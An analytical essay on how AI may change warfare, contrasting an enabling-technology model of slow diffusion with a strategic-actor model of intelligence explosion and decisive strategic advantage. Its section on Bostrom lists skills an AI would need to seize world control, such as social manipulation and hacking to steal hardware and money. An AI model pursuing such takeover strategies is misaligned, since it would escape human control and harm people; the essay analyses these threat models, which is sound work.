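# AI as an enabling technology or a strategic actor: two models behind forecasts of military change

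## Two ways of modelling AI in war

Armed forces already use artificial intelligence (AI) to sort drone video, forecast demand for spare parts and steer uncrewed vehicles, and most analysts expect them to use much more of it. Analysts disagree about how far and how fast this will change war. Some forecasts describe change over decades, while in others the world's military balance is overturned within a few years or even months. Much of this gap comes from two different ideas of what AI is. In the enabler model, AI changes war by improving many existing military tasks as organisations adopt it. In the strategic-actor model, advanced AI changes war by doing the work of strategists, planners and weapons researchers itself, at a superhuman level.

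In a hypothetical case, two nuclear-armed great powers are roughly equal in strength. One builds an AI that outperforms the best human experts at nearly every intellectual task, and the other has no equivalent. What happens to the balance of power between them over the next five years?

Under the enabler model, the shift would be modest. The leading country's analysts get through intercepted messages faster, its supply system wastes less, and its cyber units find more holes in enemy networks. But its navy still uses ships ordered a decade earlier, under officers who trained without the new system. The rival meanwhile buys or copies commercial AI and may close part of the gap. The largest effects come much later. *Engines of Power* (Ding and Dafoe, 2021) describes this pattern in earlier technologies such as electricity, whose largest effects came after decades of adoption.

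In the strategic-actor model, five years could be enough to decide the race. The leading country would have as many first-rate AI strategists and scientists as its computers could run, and it could set them all to work on beating its rival. Zweibelson (2026), in *Strong Artificial Intelligence*, an essay from the US Marine Corps University's press, argues that the winner of such a race might immediately gain a military advantage that no stock of nuclear or conventional weapons could deter.

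Both answers assume that the superhuman AI exists. They therefore differ over whether a state that has one has an enabling technology or a strategic actor, not over when it will arrive.

### Campaigns and staffs

Military writers divide war into three levels, and it matters which one an AI is supposed to work at. The tactical level covers single engagements, such as a company clearing one bunker above Omaha Beach in June 1944. The operational level covers campaigns, which are connected series of military operations meant to reach a strategic goal. In the Allied campaign in Normandy, air attacks on French railways, a deception plan, the landings and the later breakout all served one end. At the strategic level, governments decide what a war is for and where their resources go, as Roosevelt and Churchill did when they chose to defeat Germany before Japan.

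Commanders plan campaigns with a staff, whose role, according to the US Army training text *Section II Staff Structure*, is to help the commander accomplish the mission. Under the Army field manual excerpted in *Staff Positions* (2014), a coordinating staff officer may advise, plan and coordinate within one field of interest, and has no further authority unless the commander grants it. Much of what a staff produces is courses of action, each a complete option for carrying out the mission. For example, the staff that planned the 1944 invasion compared a landing at the Pas-de-Calais with one in Normandy. Nearly all of this is desk work that an AI might do, but even an AI that did all of it would have no power to give orders.

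### AI as an enabler

The best-known version of the enabler model comes from the political scientist Michael Horowitz. His *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power* (2018) argues that AI is more like the combustion engine or electricity than a missile, a submarine or a tank. AI can steer a vehicle, interpret an image or help to manage a battle. His example of image interpretation is Project Maven, a US programme to automate the analysis of drone video, which is basically the same task as tagging holiday photographs.

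Economists call this kind of technology a general-purpose technology. It has many uses, keeps improving, and needs other changes around it to bring benefits. Electricity is the standard example. Navies used it for searchlights, firing guns and radio, and factories used it to build aircraft in huge numbers.

In the enabler model, military change happens when AI helps somebody do an existing military task better. Diffusion, the spread of a technology among its users after its invention, limits the pace of change. Horowitz's example is the aircraft carrier. The British navy invented it in 1918 but at first wanted its planes to act as spotters for battleships. The carrier changed naval war when the Japanese and American navies used it as a moving airfield. The time between a capability existing and an armed force using it routinely is called the adoption lag, and in this model it accounts for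 most of the time that change takes.

People who have run large military organisations tend to find this persuasive. Richard Danzig, a former US Secretary of the Navy, is quoted in *AI and International Security* (Pruet, Makanju and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the AI company OpenAI, as saying that AI's military impact depends mostly on assimilation. He compared a military that cannot assimilate AI to a man at a feast with his jaw wired shut. Some of the obstacles are technical. *The Case for Caution* (Plummer, 2025) describes the Pentagon's computer systems as mostly 1970s-era mainframes and separate service networks that cannot safely host advanced models.

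Plummer also argues from history against hurrying. In the 1950s the US Army reorganised itself around tactical nuclear weapons, replacing its regiments with "Pentomic" battle groups built to disperse and survive. The weapons proved politically unusable, and the new groups were too small for long fighting. The episode took nearly a decade and left the Army less ready for the missions it had. This is good evidence that armies suffer badly when they guess wrong about how they will use a technology, but weaker evidence about what the technology can do. Plummer allows that AI may still prove revolutionary, and part of his case rests on how unreliable AI systems were in 2025. Their reliability can change much faster than a procurement system.

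In this model, military transformation is the accumulation of many smaller changes. Ding and Dafoe point out that analysts give such transformations names like electrification or computerisation, and that Chinese writers now speak of *zhinenghua*, or "intelligentization". Navies did not become electrified on any single date, but a fleet of 1945 plainly fought differently from one of 1880.

### AI as a strategic actor

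The strategic-actor model concerns a more capable kind of AI than most of those in Horowitz's article, and describing it requires two terms. The first, artificial general intelligence (AGI), is an AI that matches humans across the full range of cognitive work. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report, puts the threshold at roughly the level of the median human on most cognitive tasks. An example would be a single system that could draft a contract, learn an unfamiliar programming language and plan a supply convoy, each about as well as an ordinary person in the job.

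Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all cognitive work, including strategy. Genewein and colleagues require it to reliably beat tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on one problem using 2010 technology, and to finish in a tenth of the time or less. AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, does not qualify because it is superhuman only at Go. A system that could outperform a defence ministry's entire planning staff and all its laboratories would come much closer to qualifying.

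Authors do not keep to these definitions. *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection from the research organisation RAND and the University of Pennsylvania, includes each contributor's own definition of AGI. Zweibelson uses "AGI" for an intellect that greatly exceeds human abilities, which most others would call superintelligence. His claims about AGI seem much less odd when read as claims about superintelligence.

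In the strategic-actor model, AI changes war by adding a great many agents to a country's supply of minds. A good human strategist takes decades to train and cannot be duplicated. Genewein and colleagues note that the owner of a digital mind can copy it with its memory intact, speed it up with more computing power, and pass what one copy learns to the others. In *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems*, RAND testimony to the US Senate, Jim Mitre asks what Washington would do if a company could produce the equivalent of a million programmers, each as good as the top 1 per cent of humans, at the touch of a button. Zweibelson imagines ten thousand digital versions of Carl von Clausewitz, the Prussian theorist of war, devising strategy in milliseconds. He supports this picture with a fictional war in 2030 and the writings of AI futurists. He cites no test of AI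 planning, so the picture is better read as a statement of the model than as evidence for it.

On this view, the pace is limited first by how capable the AI is and how many copies the available computers can run, and then by conversion time, the time needed to turn an AI lead into usable military power. As an example, Pruet and colleagues suppose that by 2030 AI speeds up progress in undersea sensing tenfold, so that a decade brings a century's worth of advance. Before the last of the twelve planned American Columbia-class submarines made its first deployment, the science of finding submarines would be fifty years ahead of where planners had expected it to be at the end of that boat's service life. The tenfold figure is an assumption chosen to motivate the discussion, but the example shows how AI could upset nuclear deterrence, which relies heavily on hidden submarines, without any navy having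 changed how it works. Conversion time would still apply, because somebody has to manufacture the sensors and put them in the sea.

In the strategic-actor model, "transformation" means that machines take over the hardest thinking in war from people. A superhuman adviser whose advice generals always took would be enough; the AI need not have its own goals or command troops. The extreme result is a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough for its holder to impose its will on all rivals. A state that could destroy every rival's nuclear forces in one strike, without fear of retaliation, would probably have this advantage. The United States did not have it during its nuclear monopoly from 1945 to 1949, as the Soviet Union's continued control of Eastern Europe showed.

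One can accept much of the strategic-actor model and still doubt that AI would lead to world domination. The political scientist James Fearon, writing in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, argues that even AGI would not make a disarming nuclear strike reliable, because nobody could test the attack beforehand and the defender could use decoys, randomise its movements and keep its systems off any network. Mitre's own worst case, a cyber attack that leaves the victim unable to respond in kind, would be very serious but well short of world domination. Mitre thinks it could upset the military balance in key theatres.

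Present-day evidence does not show which model is right, for reasons Pruet and colleagues explain. By their rough estimate, the United States has more than five million AI chips, which could produce in a day several times as much text as all the books ever written. Yet this has not changed the foundations of national power. They suggest that either AI is not capable enough or people have not found the right way to use it, as when early factory owners used electricity only to replace their central source of mechanical power. Change should come slowly if people still have to learn how to use AI, as they did with electricity, but if AI is not capable enough, the next generation of models might supply the missing capability all at once.

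### Who holds which model

Defence scholars, officers and officials tend to favour the enabler model, while people at AI companies or in AI risk research tend to favour the strategic-actor model. Decision-makers hear both views. Jack Shanahan, a retired US Air Force lieutenant general, told Pruet and colleagues that leaders are torn between claims that AI will end the human race and claims that it cannot add four-digit numbers.

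The best-known map of the debate draws its lines elsewhere. Webster (2025), in *Sprinters, Marathoners & Skeptics on the Future of AI & Power*, divides those who work on AI and national security into three camps:

- Sprinters think AGI is imminent and will give the first country to reach it a lasting, probably permanent, advantage. Webster names Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Elon Musk.
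- Marathoners expect AI to spread sector by sector, without AGI by 2030 and perhaps without it ever. He thinks most experts in both the United States and China belong here.
- Skeptics, among them the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, put AGI decades away if it comes at all.

The camps also differ over consequences, but the main division is over when AGI will arrive. In August 2025, Webster recommended the marathoners' approach for now because AGI looked unlikely in the near term. The following year, Genewein and colleagues cited AI-produced mathematical proofs and the translation of a 500,000-line program into another language in under two weeks. A marathoner persuaded by this evidence to expect AGI in 2028 would become something like a sprinter, but might still believe that armed forces will take thirty years to use it well. Someone who thinks superintelligence is fifty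 years off but expects it to run whole campaigns is a skeptic in Webster's scheme, yet holds the strategic-actor model.

Zweibelson has his own three "tribes", and one of the divisions between them is closer to the difference between the two models. His "boomers" believe AI will never be more than a useful technology under human control. His "doomers" and "groomers" both expect it to become far more than that, but disagree about whether the result will be ruin or plenty.

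People are harder to place than these schemes suggest. Webster counts Ben Buchanan among the sprinters, as one of a group in the US national security community that reached this view partly on technical grounds. A military imprint published Zweibelson's essay. Plummer, who wants the Pentagon to go slowly, is a former Army officer who now works for Americans for Responsible Innovation, which lobbies on AI policy. RAND, a long-established defence research organisation, now has a Center for the Geopolitics of AGI. Horowitz called AI an enabler in 2018, in an article he deliberately confined to narrow systems, and co-edited the 2025 collection on the AGI race. In that collection, Sarah Kreps describes AGI as a kind of "cognitive infrastructure", which is much closer to an enabling technology than to a strategic actor.

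OpenAI's paper draws on both models. It begins with marine chronometers and the telegraph, as a history of general-purpose technologies might, then turns to what would let AI exceed humans at devising strategy. Allan Dafoe's work also covers both. According to *Allan Dafoe*, a short biography from the Oxford Martin School, he researched peace between great powers at Yale, founded the Centre for the Governance of AI, and is now director of frontier safety and governance at Google DeepMind. He co-wrote DeepMind's report on the road to superintelligence and *Engines of Power*, the leading paper on the enabler model. *Engines of Power* includes a caveat, which its admirers sometimes leave out, that some AI systems have autonomy, unlike electricity.

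## Why the enabler model predicts gradual change

In the enabler model, a technology strengthens an armed force only after a long chain of steps. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, whom Webster counts among the skeptics, name the civilian steps in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. Invention is the development of new methods, such as large language models. Innovation turns those methods into products. Adoption happens when a person, team or firm decides to use a product. Diffusion is the wider spread of that use, and it may require changes to organisations, laws and social norms. Armed forces also have to retrain their people and rewrite their doctrine, the official principles by which they fight.

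### From invention to military effect

Radio took twelve years to go from a laboratory effect to equipment for warships. According to Ding and Dafoe, Heinrich Hertz demonstrated radio waves in 1888, and the British fleet received wireless telegraphs in 1900. AI products face a similar delay wherever mistakes can do serious harm. Narayanan and Kapoor give two examples, reported in the British magazine Prospect. Hospital systems for predicting conditions such as sepsis often failed in real use. Self-driving cars now carry passengers in American cities, but they took far longer to develop than people expected because so many unusual situations arise on the road. A military system must also withstand an enemy who tries to jam, hack and deceive it.

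A new technology usually also depends on other inventions. Factory owners who replaced a steam engine with an electric motor saved little energy. The large gains came when they gave each machine its own motor, a change that depended on progress in machine tools and electric storage. Military AI similarly depends on computing hardware, secure networks and usable data. The Council on Foreign Relations' *DoD's AI Balancing Act* (2025) notes that the US Department of Defense often lacks the large, clean and secure datasets that AI systems need.

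Reorganisation can take even longer, because some people lose power. The US Navy could have used radio from 1899 but took about fifteen years to integrate it, because senior officers saw it as a threat to their authority aboard their ships. Horowitz's 2018 article describes the same problem with AI. Project Maven was comparatively easy to introduce because software that sorts drone video threatens nobody's career, whereas swarms of cheap drones would threaten the fighter pilots who dominate the US Air Force. The US Navy also chose an uncrewed refuelling aircraft over an armed drone based on its X-47B prototype, and Horowitz suggests that people may come to see that choice as an early sign of decline.

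Militaries also need people with the skills to use a new technology. Before the First World War, an electrician-sergeant in the US Army earned about $40 a month, while a civilian with similar skills earned about $100. In 1890 Bradley Fiske, a naval officer and inventor, proposed a corps of military electricians, and a vice-president of General Electric formed one in 1898, during the war with Spain. The Pentagon has similar difficulties with AI today. The Council on Foreign Relations blames the Pentagon's slow start on decades-old rules for acquisition and oversight, a lack of in-house technical expertise, and AI's development in private industry.

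Doctrine is harder to speed up than hiring, because someone has to devise a better way to fight. Andrew Marshall, who long directed the Pentagon's Office of Net Assessment, held that technology makes a military revolution possible but that it happens only with new concepts of operation and, often, new organisations. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, applied his test to AI in an undated essay and found that neither the United States nor China had yet changed its military organisations because of AI.

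The last step is a measurable effect. For radio, this came in the First World War, when British interception of German naval signals became, in many assessments, the most important single factor in defeating the U-boats. Ding and Dafoe concede that military effectiveness is much harder to measure than economic productivity. A factory owner sees output every month, but an army may wait decades for a war that tests its reforms, and until then sceptical officers have little reason to give way.

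### Who gains from an enabling technology

Horowitz bases his conclusions about the balance of power on his adoption capacity theory. How fast a military innovation spreads depends on how much money it requires and how far an organisation must change to use it. If rivals can copy it easily, the first country to have it gains little. If it is expensive or disruptive, the few armed forces that manage it may keep an advantage for years. Every country in Europe had access to railways, rifles and the telegraph at about the same time in the mid-nineteenth century, but Prussia was the first to combine them to move armies quickly. In 1940 the French and British had tanks, trucks, radios and aircraft, as the Germans did, but the Germans had a better idea of how to use them together.

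Training an advanced AI system takes a great deal of computing hardware, but the trained system is software that is easy to copy and needs much less computing power to run. Horowitz therefore considers two outcomes. If military AI stays close to commercial AI, it will spread quickly and narrow the gaps between countries, including the gap between the United States and China. Rich states with few potential recruits, such as Australia, could substitute machines for soldiers. Because their systems would be roughly equal in quality, the great powers might go back to competing in numbers. But the most important military uses, such as software that coordinates a whole battle at machine speed, may have no civilian counterpart. Rivals would struggle to copy such software, and the first country to build it could gain a larger and longer lead.

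In both cases, much depends on which armed force reorganises well. Horowitz sees a danger for the United States because a leading military tends to believe it is ahead until it has lost its lead.

Horowitz expected narrow systems to matter most for the next two decades, but that expectation has not held up. By late 2025, according to the Council on Foreign Relations, the Pentagon's AI work had expanded to general language models that help senior officials with scenario planning and courses of action. His reasoning about organisations may still apply to such models, but he did not write it with them in mind. He says only one thing about AGI, which is that no country seems likely to gain a large enough lead to lock in its advantage before others catch up, a judgement he does not argue for at any length.

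### Ding and Dafoe on electricity

Ding and Dafoe disagree with Horowitz about who gains, but they give the fullest account of why the gains come late. They call the process a "general-purpose military transformation". Its effects are broad, partly indirect and delayed because of the nature of general-purpose technologies.

An enabling technology has broad effects because so many parts of an armed force can use it. Nuclear fission had essentially one military application, while computers affect targeting, supply, code-breaking and much else. With so many applications, even experts guess badly about which will matter. Writers between 1889 and 1911 expected electric shocks and invisible rays to destroy armies. Fiske, one of the best-informed people on the subject, declared in 1904 that radio had "no military usefulness whatever". Electricity turned out to matter mostly for communications, lighting,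 power and the control of guns. Dreadnought battleships could shoot at long range because electrical range finders and communications let one central position direct all their heavy guns.

Electricity's indirect effects came through industry. Electric motors let factories standardise their work and expand, which made mass production possible. Britain had 154 aeroplanes in August 1914, and four years later its factories were building 30,000 a year. American industry built more than 250,000 planes in the Second World War, more than Britain and Germany combined. Electrified industry could produce on this scale when governments paid for it, though Ding and Dafoe do not separate electricity's contribution from that of wartime spending. They are surely right that anyone who looked only for electric weapons would have missed most of electricity's military importance.

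The delay comes from the complementary inventions, new skills and reorganisation that a general-purpose technology requires. Electric motors provided just under 5 per cent of the mechanical power installed in American factories in 1899 and 55 per cent in 1919. The full gain in productivity came only in the 1920s, four decades after the dynamo and the light bulb, once owners had changed the layout of their factories.

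For armed forces, Ding and Dafoe trace two electrical innovations, each in a service that adopted it early and another that adopted it late:

| Innovation and service | First equipped | First used in war | In wide use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radio, navies | 1900 (British fleet) | 1904–05 (Russo-Japanese War) | 1914 (Royal Navy) |
| Radio, air forces | 1916–18 | First World War, with very poor results | 1938 (Germany) |
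| Electric firing of guns, navies | Early 1870s (British navy) | First World War | 1914 (half the British battle fleet) |
| Electric firing of guns, armies | 1950s (American electric-powered miniguns) | 1960s (Vietnam War) | 1960s (American forces in Vietnam) |

These rows are not equally good evidence. The minigun was a new kind of weapon, so it is odd to treat it as a late copy of a naval system. Radio is a bigger problem for the theory, because the Royal Navy went from its first sets to wide use in fourteen years. Ding and Dafoe compare electricity with the submarine, which had few other uses and took effect quickly. But the submarine took almost as long as radio to spread. The US Navy introduced the first modern submarine in 1900, and all the leading navies had substantial submarine fleets by 1913. A single application of a general-purpose technology can apparently spread about as fast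 as a weapon. Electricity took decades because its many applications accumulated over time, and some, such as radar, did not appear until the 1940s.

This makes the theory easier to defend, because quick successes no longer count against it. Perry World House's *AI on the Frontline* reports that Project Maven went from training its algorithms to live operations in under a year. That is compatible with a forty-year transformation of the American armed forces, just as early radio was compatible with slow electrification.

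### Why the civilian economy matters

Most uses of a general-purpose technology are civilian, so most of its engineers, suppliers and technical standards are civilian too. Until 1898, for example, the US military always preferred direct current in its coastal forts, while industry was moving to alternating current. Separate power systems became expensive to maintain, and the military eventually accepted the commercial standard.

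Ding and Dafoe test the point by comparing Britain with Russia. Before 1914, the Russian military promoted electrification by sponsoring research, training scientists and subsidising domestic firms. Its electric mines damaged two British ships in the Crimean War, and in 1904 it jammed the radios of Japanese battleships. But Russia had no leading electrical companies, and it bought high-voltage transformers and measuring instruments abroad until the war cut off its imports. At Tannenberg in 1914, one of its two main armies had only 25 telephones and a few Morse machines. The Germans learned the Russians' marching orders from their poorly protected communications and took 100,000 prisoners.

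To test whether Russia was simply behind in everything, Ding and Dafoe look at submarines, where it did much better. Russia had 18 diesel-electric boats before the war, and its Bars class sank eight merchant ships in the Baltic in 1916–17, against fifteen for British submarines there. Ding and Dafoe conclude that general poverty or a backward military culture is unlikely to explain the electrical failure. The comparison supports their conclusion but does not settle it, because a submarine service needs a small group of specialists, whereas an army's signals need skilled people everywhere. A country short of educated people in general would show the same pattern, whatever the state of its electrical firms.

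If Ding and Dafoe are right, AI would strengthen countries that already have both a strong military and a strong civilian AI sector, rather than level the balance of power as Horowitz thought it might. A wide supply of ordinary AI engineers would matter more than a few star researchers. If the delay were as long as electricity's, it would last until around the 2050s, counting from the breakthroughs of the early 2010s. Ding and Dafoe think that forecasters who expect substantial military change within ten to twenty years, including Horowitz, confuse rapid progress in a field with rapid adoption by armed forces.

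Besides their caveat about autonomy, Ding and Dafoe warn that military competition and the international system may differ too much from those of the late nineteenth century for the comparison to hold. A footnote adds that the wait for a new general-purpose technology to raise productivity seems to have shortened over time. Of these, autonomy could weaken the forecast most, because a system that can find and carry out its own uses needs fewer people to learn about it first, but Ding and Dafoe mention it in only one sentence.

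### Applying the argument to AGI

In *The Cost of the AGI Delusion* (*Foreign Affairs*, 2025), Horowitz and Lauren Kahn use the same reasoning against the idea of a race to AGI. They argue that Washington should treat competition with China as a marathon. Researchers do not agree on what AGI is, so nobody can say where the finish line lies, and even a transformative model would still have to be adopted and spread. Nicolaus Otto, a German, built the modern combustion engine in 1876, but cars took decades to become common, and an American firm, Ford, was the first to dominate the market, through better production methods rather than better engines.

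Horowitz and Kahn think China understands the importance of adoption better than the United States does. China's AI Plus initiative aims for widespread adoption in particular industries by 2027, and Beijing wants AI to be part of the country's infrastructure by 2030. They want the United States to train its officials, modernise its data and hardware, and spend billions of dollars on procurement. They still support AI research, and note that much of what helps adoption would also speed up the development of more advanced systems.

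Part of Horowitz and Kahn's case has dated quickly. They wrote that the best models still suffered from shallow reasoning, poor generalisation, a lack of long-term memory and hallucinations, much as in 2022, and concluded that superintelligence was unlikely to be imminent. Models still hallucinate, but within a year AI systems had produced the mathematical proofs and the translated 500,000-line program that Genewein and colleagues cite, which are hard to reconcile with shallow reasoning. Horowitz and Kahn also cite surveys in which 88 per cent of companies' AI pilot projects never reach production. That figure partly reflects the weaker products of the time, but they also blame poor integration and companies choosing the wrong problem, which a better model would not necessarily fix.

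In *AGI is not a milestone*, Narayanan and Kapoor expect no sudden shock to the economy even if a company builds AGI. Technical advances affect the economy only when people adopt them widely, they argue, and for earlier general-purpose technologies that took decades. Better models therefore do not refute their argument. A critic would have to show that some important effect does not depend on diffusion, or that diffusion itself has become much faster.

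### How well the electricity analogy holds

The military version of the theory rests largely on one historical case, as Ding and Dafoe admit. The economic version has more support. Steam power, electricity and computers all came before a wave of productivity growth, and in the 1980s economists complained that they could see computers everywhere except in the productivity statistics. But no comparable body of research shows how long armed forces took to absorb steam or computers, so most of the precision in a military forecast for the 2050s comes from evidence about American factories.

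The expected length of the wait also depends on the starting date. Horowitz and Kahn date electricity from Benjamin Franklin in 1752, while Ding and Dafoe date it from the dynamos of the 1860s and 1870s. If AI were dated from the first computer programs of the 1950s instead of the breakthroughs of the 2010s, much of the wait would already be over. *AI and the Two Margins of Work* (2026) tries to measure the technologies on the same basis, by counting the years from breakthrough to first usable product. It counts fourteen for electricity and six each for computing and AI. The endpoints are debatable (for AI they are an image-recognition system of 2012 and the language model GPT-2 of 2019), but the counts suggest that the early steps have become shorter.

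Software also spreads faster than electrical wiring did. According to the *Anthropic Economic Index report* (2025), electricity took more than 30 years to reach American farms after it had reached the cities, while the share of US employees who use AI at work doubled in two years to 40 per cent. *Generative AI in Higher Education* (2025) found that 80 per cent of students at one American college had taken up AI within two years of ChatGPT's release, with no sign of the usual slow start. The students already owned the devices, and the service was free.

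The Pentagon's AI strategy of January 2026 requires it to adopt the most advanced models within 30 days of their release. According to War on the Rocks, an online defence magazine, the strategy also created a Barrier Removal Board, which can waive rules on testing, contracting and hiring unless they are written into law.

Defenders of the enabler model reply that using a chatbot is not the same as rebuilding an organisation around it. The evidence mostly supports them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) reports that AI has spread faster in the United States than the internet did, but that reported use ranges from 18 per cent in the information sector to 1.4 per cent in construction and agriculture. Firms are adopting AI more slowly than their own workers, as they did with electricity and the personal computer. War on the Rocks predicts that, without new policy, trained people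 and infrastructure, military adoption will stay confined to a few enthusiastic offices. A 30-day rule removes the delay in getting a model, but the department must still work out how to use it.

Physical systems are slower still to adopt. The Carnegie Endowment's *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the US Military* (2026), which draws on interviews with people in the Pentagon, Ukraine's armed forces and the defence industry, uses autonomous drones as its example and treats them as among the hardest cases. Purely software AI tools are simpler to build and spread, but they also face technical limits, institutional inertia and integration problems. Organisations can even become slower at adopting AI. When the Pentagon placed its AI office under its research office, officials promised no extra layers of review. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Is the Pentagon Slowing Artificial Intelligence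 Adoption?* predicted more review, because AI projects would now have to go through the ordinary budget process.

The absence of a large military effect so far is weak evidence for either model. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the forecasting debate, notes that electricity also produced no measurable productivity gains for decades, so a lag is to be expected even from a technology that eventually transforms everything.

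The most serious difficulty for the model is that AI might help with its own adoption, whereas electricity could not redesign factories or train electricians. AI already writes software, and a more capable system might clean an armed force's data, connect its old computers, draft its manuals and tutor its recruits. According to the review, people who expect rapid diffusion argue that the historical precedents may not apply to systems that can speed up their own integration. Their opponents answer that regulation, liability, infrastructure and organisational change will delay adoption however capable the AI becomes.

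"However capable" seems too strong. Much of the delay described above came from a shortage of skilled people and from slow intellectual work, and capable AI would directly relieve both. The remaining delays are physical or political. A navy would still have to build the ships, Congress would have to vote the money, and admirals would have to accept losing authority. Frightened governments can hurry political decisions, as the Barrier Removal Board suggests, though at some risk. The Carnegie Endowment recommends modernising tests and oversight rather than abolishing them, since they also keep bad systems out of service.

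The enabler model's forecast that military change will take decades is most convincing for changes that need new equipment, mass retraining and a new distribution of authority. It is much less convincing for planning, analysis and research, because a small group could hand that work to an AI without changing the rest of the armed force.

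## Why the strategic-actor model predicts sudden change

The strategic-actor model starts with the possibility that an AI could do the work of the small group of researchers who improve AI. Its owner could then use it to build a better AI, and use that one to build a better one still. The British mathematician I. J. Good described this feedback loop in 1965 and called it an "intelligence explosion". He wrote that the first machine to far surpass people at all intellectual work would be "the last invention that man need ever make".

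Later writers extended Good's loop into a chain that ends in military dominance:

1. AI takes over AI research.
2. Research speeds up, and AI's abilities jump from roughly human to far beyond human.
3. The owner runs many copies of the new system, each much faster than a person.
4. The copies work together on strategy, cyber operations and weapons research.
5. A small lead over rivals grows into a very large one.

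One slow step would delay everything after it. Proponents of this forecast argue for the first three steps in detail, often with numbers. They give far less support for the claims that an AI skilled at AI research will also be skilled at strategy, or that a lead in AI will soon become an advantage on the battlefield.

### Bostrom's cognitive superpowers

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the best-known early account in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). He considered what an AI would need to be good at in order to take control of the world, and named six "cognitive superpowers". *Superintelligence 8*, an online reading group's guide to the chapter, lists them with their uses:

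- Intelligence amplification, for improving its own intelligence.
- Strategising, for achieving distant goals and overcoming opposition.
- Social manipulation, for winning support and getting people to do what it wants.
- Hacking, for stealing hardware, money and infrastructure.
- Technology research, for creating military force, surveillance or space transport.
- Economic productivity, for earning the money to pay for all this.

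Of the skills Bostrom lists, strategising is the closest to the work of a military staff. He argues that an AI strong in one of these skills could use it to acquire the others, so he doesn't need to explain separately how an AI would become a superhuman strategist. For example, an AI that was very good at AI research might give itself the social skills it lacked.

The superpowers are relative to rivals' abilities, so a system loses its superpower at strategising once a rival is equally good at it. This is why the model puts so much weight on being first. The first system could gain a decisive strategic advantage, which Bostrom defines as technological and other advantages sufficient for complete world domination. He mainly had in mind an AI that acts for itself, but most of the military forecasts put a government in the AI's place. In those forecasts, the AI does not need to escape anyone's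 control, but officials have to decide to use it.

### AI that does AI research

The fullest argument for the first two steps is in *Situational Awareness*, an essay by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner. Aschenbrenner (2024) calls AGI by 2027 "strikingly plausible". In the chapter *II. From AGI to Superintelligence*, he argues that automating AI research would be enough to set off an intelligence explosion, even if the rest of the economy were not automated. People do AI research entirely on computers. They read papers, think of an idea, write code to test it and interpret the result. Automating these tasks does not require solving robotics first or waiting for slow lab work such as growing cells.

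Aschenbrenner estimates that the chips available by about 2027 could run the equivalent of 100 million human researchers, if a person thinks at roughly 100 tokens (fragments of words) per minute. A leading company had a few hundred researchers when he wrote. He expects the increase to speed up progress in algorithms only about tenfold, which would still fit a decade of progress into one year. He considers that another jump as large as the one from GPT-2 to GPT-4, which he compares to the difference between a preschooler and a smart high-school student.

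Aschenbrenner expects far less than a millionfold speed-up because researchers need computing power for their experiments, and automated researchers would have no more of it than human ones. He considers this the most important bottleneck, but argues that researchers can test many ideas on a small scale. The original Transformer, the design behind today's language models, needed only eight chips for a few days, for example. His colleagues at AI companies told him that avoiding bugs and running only the most informative experiments would cut the computing power needed for most projects by a factor of three to ten.

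Aschenbrenner's friend James Bradbury raised a good objection. Tens of thousands of academics already work on machine learning, yet they contribute little to the most advanced systems, apparently because they lack computing power. Aschenbrenner replies that most of them work on other problems and do not know the companies' unpublished methods. This may well explain why they contribute little, but the tenfold figure is still a judgement. He supports it mainly by saying he finds it hard to believe that 100 million excellent researchers could not achieve it.

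Another difficulty is that ideas become harder to find as a field matures. Aschenbrenner's answer can be put as a calculation. Suppose that multiplying research effort by 10 multiplies the efficiency of AI algorithms by 10^*r*. Once AIs do the research, more efficient algorithms also increase research effort, because the same chips can run more AI researchers. If *r* is greater than 1, each gain in efficiency leads to a larger one, and progress accelerates. If *r* is less than 1, the gains shrink and the explosion dies out. Aschenbrenner estimates that algorithms became about 100 times more efficient in four years while a leading company's research staff grew perhaps tenfold, which makes *r* about 2.

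Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, also conclude from the empirical evidence that the loop could overcome diminishing returns. But Aschenbrenner's rough calculation attributes all the progress of those four years to researchers, when their employers were also buying far more chips for experiments. The value of *r* for researchers alone must therefore be lower than 2, and it could be below 1. This value matters because the supply of chips would hardly change during a rapid explosion. Aschenbrenner also argues that going from hundreds of researchers to 100 million would give a huge one-time boost even if the loop then died away.

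Aschenbrenner also allows that the last tenth of a researcher's job may be hard to automate. In his slower scenario, AI speeds up the work by 1.5 to 2 times in 2026–27, more than 3 times in 2027–28, and 10 times in 2028–29, when superintelligence also arrives.

The first step has at least begun. Amodei, who runs Anthropic, reports in *The Adolescence of Technology* that AI writes much of the company's code and already substantially speeds up work on its next models. He thinks AI may be only one or two years from building its own successor without human help. He has a commercial interest in people believing this, but he also has evidence that outsiders lack.

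### A scenario with dates

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), the best-known forecast of this kind, is based on the same loop. It follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, month by month as the company uses each AI to help build the next. A "progress multiplier" measures how much AI speeds up the research. A multiplier of 1.5 means that OpenBrain makes as much progress in algorithms in one week as it would in a week and a half without AI.

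| Date in the scenario | System | Who does the research | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2026 | Agent-1 | Human researchers with AI assistants | 1.5 |
| January 2027 | Agent-2 | Human researchers, each managing a team of AIs | 3 |
| March 2027 | Agent-3 | 200,000 copies, equal to 50,000 of the best human coders at 30 times human speed | 4 |
| September 2027 | Agent-4 | 300,000 copies at about 50 times human speed | 50 |

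Kokotajlo and colleagues account for the shortage of computing power. The copies of Agent-4 would do as much work in a year as 15 million human researchers, but would speed up progress only fiftyfold. The multiplier also leaves out the half of AI progress that comes from additional computing power, so Agent-3's fourfold speedup only about doubles the overall pace.

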